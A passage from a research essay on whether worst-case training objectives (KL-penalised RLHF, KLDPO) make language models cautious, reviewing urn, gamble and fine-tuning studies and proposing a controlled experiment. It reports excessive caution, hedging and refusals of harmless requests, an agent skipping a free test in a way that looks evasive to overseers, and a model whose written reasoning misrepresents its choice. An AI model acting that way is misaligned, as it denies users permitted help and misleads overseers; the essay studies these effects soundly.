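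Skipping the test would look careless or evasive to an overseer, although it follows from an attempt to be robust. The developer could prevent it by making the agent keep to its first plan, but the agent's choices would then depend on options it no longer has. The developer could also have the agent average over the possible proportions instead of planning for the worst one. An agent that averages and updates by Bayes' rule never has a reason to avoid a free test.

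Retraining in stages can also undo a worst-case choice. As explained earlier, the KL penalty in RLHF is equivalent to an adversary that alters rewards, and a larger β gives that adversary more freedom. Suppose a developer trains with β = 1, makes the resulting policy the new reference policy, and trains again on the same rewards. The best policy after the second round is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

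where π_ref is the original reference policy. This is the policy that a single round with β = 0.5 would have produced. In the earlier example of two equally likely replies whose rewards differ by one point, the split is 73 to 27 after the first round and 88 to 12 after the second. Each round guards against the same amount of reward error measured from its own starting point, but together they guard against only half as much, in terms of β, measured from the original one. If the developer keeps the original reference policy in both rounds, the second round has the same best policy as the first.

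## What do measurements on trained models show?

Most language models tested on Ellsberg's urns choose the urn with known odds, and ordinary fine-tuning can make a model strongly averse to risk. None of the studies behind these findings reports worst-case training. A model's caution is therefore poor evidence that its training objective was ambiguity-averse. To find out what a worst-case objective adds, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in the objective.

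### Language models at Ellsberg's urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Ellsberg's choice to open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. The researchers varied the prize, shuffled the order of the options and counted how often each model chose the urn with the known ratio. Most models chose it nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

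One version of Olmo3-7B, trained to follow instructions but not to reason before answering, mostly chose between the urns by the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent between them. Tak and colleagues also changed some models' internal activations to imitate sadness, which makes people less averse to ambiguity. This moved Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B towards indifference, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

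A score near 100 percent does not necessarily show strong aversion. Both urns offered the same prize and the model had to pick one, so a model that rated them equally but always broke ties in favour of the known urn would also score 100 percent. The questions also concerned only red balls, so a model could make the same choices because it pessimistically estimated that the unknown urn held fewer red balls than black.

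In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put Ellsberg's own pair of questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. The pair covers both colours, so a belief that one colour is rare cannot explain the answers. All 400 responses showed Ellsberg's pattern. Of the study's 16 questions about preferences and beliefs, this was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

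But 100 runs of one model are not like 100 people. In Dembo and colleagues' study of 154 people, about as many made choices explained by fixed probabilities as by attitudes to ambiguity. A language model that always gives the most common human answer would hide such a split. The questions are also famous, so the models' training data probably includes them and the usual answers.

A tester could measure how strong the aversion is by lowering the known urn's prize until the model switches to the unknown one. The table shows the prize at which the model should switch if a dollar is one unit of utility and the adversary can change only the unknown odds.

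| Attitude to the unknown urn | Known prize at the switch if the unknown urn pays 30 | Known prize at the switch if the unknown urn pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No aversion, but ties go to the known urn | 30 | 3 |
| KL ball of 0.082 nats | 18 | 1.80 |
| Multiplier with θ = 16.7 | 18 | 2.87 |

All three attitudes produce a score of 100 percent when the prizes are equal. Testing with unequal prizes shows whether a model has a real aversion or only a habit of breaking ties, and testing with small prizes shows whether the aversion takes the form of a ball or a multiplier.

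### Choices with known odds

Tak and colleagues also offered models a sure payment or a gamble with stated odds. The gamble's average payout ranged from 15 percent below the sure payment to 15 percent above it. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched sharply from the payment to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more, although the prompt contained no instruction to maximise winnings. Without reasoning, many models' choices hardly depended on which option was worth more.

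Qwen3-4B was nearly neutral towards known risks but preferred the urn with known odds. Multiplier preferences predict this combination if the adversary can't change stated odds. A model that disliked variable payouts would also have avoided some of the favourable gambles. But a pessimistic belief about red balls, or a habit of breaking ties in favour of the known urn, could also explain the urn result.

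Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve of the models they tested were risk-averse. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers summarised the choices with the formula

$$V=\mu-\rho\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and ρ measures risk aversion. The estimates of ρ ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose a portfolio returns 10 percent on average with a standard deviation of 20. By this formula, Qwen would accept a return of 9.0 percent in exchange for halving the standard deviation, and Ministral would accept 5.8 percent.

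The two studies may be compatible. Buchanan and Foster measured what a model chooses before it can reason, and they leave open whether the preference persists after the model reasons. They also described risk by a standard deviation, whereas Tak and colleagues stated the chance of winning, which makes the average easy to calculate. To predict how a deployed model will behave, a tester should therefore use the same format and amount of reasoning as in deployment.

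The models' preferences were partly coherent. Every model preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk, and preferences were rarely circular. But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the first two. When the two portfolios were identical, most models favoured one of the labels. These effects matter little when one option is much better, but they could determine the answer in an urn test where the model is close to indifferent.

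*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely a chooser follows expected utility. In simulations, choices with unknown odds were enough to estimate this sensitivity, but they revealed little about the chooser's beliefs and tastes. Choices with known odds should in theory reveal the tastes, but replacing some of the unknown-odds choices with known-odds ones narrowed the estimates by less than 1 percent. Choices with known odds may therefore fail to separate doubt from risk aversion unless the tester picks informative gambles and offers enough of them.

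Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using tasks involving insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. Helzner varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and detected an effect on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method assumes the chooser has definite probabilities, so Helzner does not present the urn results as a test of ambiguity aversion.

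### How ordinary fine-tuning changed one model

In an older experiment, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B, a model that had little previous alignment training. They trained separate copies to be harmless, helpful or honest, and another copy to be all three. When they asked the original model about its attitude to risk, most of its answers were risk-neutral. The copy trained to be all three gave a risk-averse answer 98 percent of the time.

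That copy also invested less. In one task, a model had 10 dollars and could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The average gain was zero, so even someone slightly averse to risk should invest nothing, which makes the amount invested a poor measure of how strong the aversion is. A choice between a stock index fund and Treasury notes is more informative because investors usually expect a higher return for holding stocks. The fine-tuned copies also chose more conservatively in that task, and an instruction to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change.

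The researchers then had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict how much the companies would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless copy and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three qualities. The last copy's scores no longer predicted investment on their own. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as excessive caution, but a model that avoids committing itself could also average near zero. Distinguishing evasion from pessimism would require looking at the individual answers.

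The experiment shows that training on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty can change a model's attitude to risk even when the objective includes no adversary. However, Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, and current models may respond differently.

The urn results make it even harder to infer a model's objective from its choices, because ordinary models already pick the known urn so often that robust training can barely raise the rate. Suppose a tester thinks a developer is equally likely to have used an ordinary or a worst-case objective. If ordinary models pick the known urn 97 percent of the time and robustly trained ones 99 percent, seeing one such pick raises the probability of a worst-case objective only from 50 to 50.5 percent.

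### Imitation and prompts

Language models learn from text by people, many of whom avoid losses and unknown odds. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models copy a bias even when the text calls it a bias. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 read research summaries about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then accepted or rejected coin-flip bets. The summaries came from three reviews, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The loss aversion reported in the text predicted the loss aversion in the models' choices.

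The prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged the models to copy it. In another experiment, without this instruction, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would rather have 12 than 11, so this is no evidence that people like Tenits better, but the models still favoured the currency that people had supposedly chosen. The experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't prove that training on such texts has the same effect, though it seems likely.

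Human feedback is another possible source. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. They conjecture that developers' growing use of RLHF is part of the reason, but newer models also differ in size, design and training data.

Caution can also come from the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express mild fear, it never gambled. A deployed model with an anxious persona might therefore seem cautious by disposition, even though a different system prompt would remove the caution.

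A model may also try to guess what a test expects. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose between receiving 20 and 30 dollars. Most of its written reasoning was about whether the user wanted it to admit that an AI has no preferences. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" but then chose the 30 dollars. A model's explanation of a cautious choice may be just as unreliable as evidence of what caused the choice.

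### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor w before rescaling, and z is 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for others, the trait's share changes by

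$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where the bars denote averages over the model's replies before the update. The trait spreads if the replies that have it tend to score well for any reason. In language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

Suppose 40 percent of a model's replies are thorough and the rest are brief, and that caveats appear in 70 percent of the thorough replies and 20 percent of the brief ones. The reward model gives one extra point for thoroughness and nothing for caveats. The best policy under RLHF with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a thorough reply by e, which raises the share of thorough replies to 64 percent. As a result, the share of all replies with caveats rises from 40 to 52 percent.

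A worst-case objective can weaken this effect. If the scores of thorough replies are uncertain, with a variance of 1.2, and those of brief replies are not, the adjusted reward with θ = 1 cuts the thorough replies' lead from 1 to 0.4. Caveats then rise only to 45 percent, so in this example the model trained against the worst case hedges less than the ordinary one. If the brief replies had the uncertain scores instead, the adjustment would increase the lead and make caveats more common.

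Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Such measurements might show whether hedging increases because graders reward it or because it accompanies something else they reward.

### From trained choices to a general attitude

Training a model directly on risky choices can give it a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the choice probabilities implied by a target value of ρ. They trained one model with a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and another with a target of 0.0045. On portfolios left out of training, the models had values of 0.000087 and 0.00456.

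Both models became less risk-averse than the original, whose ρ was about 0.009, but one of them would make some safe choices more often. An example is the choice between a portfolio that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 20 and one that returns 14 percent with a standard deviation of 40. Under the fitted formulas, the original model would pick the safer portfolio 57 percent of the time, the nearly risk-neutral model 2 percent and the other trained model 80 percent. The original weighed risk heavily but chose almost at random, whereas training made the other model much more decisive, so a model can make more safe choices even when its risk aversion has fallen.

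These tests used only portfolios, so they don't show whether the trained models would also give more cautious advice on other subjects, such as a database upgrade. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) gives some reason to expect that they would. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and found a direction in its internal activations that tracked its preferences. Adding this direction to the activations while the model was running made its choices more risk-seeking, and subtracting it made them more risk-averse. The same intervention also changed how risky the model rated everyday acts such as forging a signature, and what it wrote about risk.

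The result suggests that gambles and ordinary risks share part of an internal representation in that model. One intervention changed both the model's choices and its judgement of how risky things are, which shows how caution and pessimism could become linked. But Zhu and colleagues did not retrain the model, and training on gambles might change only its answers to gambles.

Experiments on other traits have had mixed results. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated OpenAI research that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement carried over to subjects left out of training. With other models, the effects were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. So even a trait that training rewards directly may not generalize.

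A worst-case objective acts less directly than any of this training. Buchanan and Foster showed their model the choices that a person with the target attitude would make, whereas KLDPO only reweights ordinary comparisons. It could not teach a model to prefer the partial database upgrade if every annotator had preferred the full one. The training examples don't show the developer's aversion to ambiguity, so the model can't copy it from them. The model could acquire it only if replies that express such an aversion happened to score well.

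### A comparison that would isolate the objective

Xu and colleagues trained DPO and KLDPO models on the same data but measured neither refusals nor attitudes to risk, and the studies of risk and ambiguity did not vary the objective in this way. A better experiment would train three copies of one model on the same comparisons, the first with ordinary DPO, the second with KLDPO, and the third with ordinary DPO but with β multiplied by 1 + 1/θ. For a flexible policy, the second and third should behave alike. If both hedged more than the first, it would probably be because they stayed closer to the reference policy, which a developer can achieve without a worst-case objective.

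Each trait needs its own measurement. The researchers could test for evasiveness by counting refusals of harmless and harmful requests. They could test for pessimism by comparing the model's stated probabilities with known frequencies, such as 5 failures in 100 upgrades. To measure caution, they could offer gambles with certified odds, and to measure ambiguity aversion, they could offer bets on urns, using both colours and unequal prizes. If refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 to 4 percent, a standard test would need about 1,140 prompts per copy of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with several random seeds, since two runs with the same objective can produce somewhat different models.

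The data should also come in two versions, one in which most annotators prefer plain answers and a minority prefer hedged ones, and one in which these preferences are reversed. Since KLDPO weakens majority preferences, the model should hedge more with the first version and less with the second. If it hedged more with both, and the copy with the larger β did not, that would be evidence that the worst-case objective itself encourages hedging.
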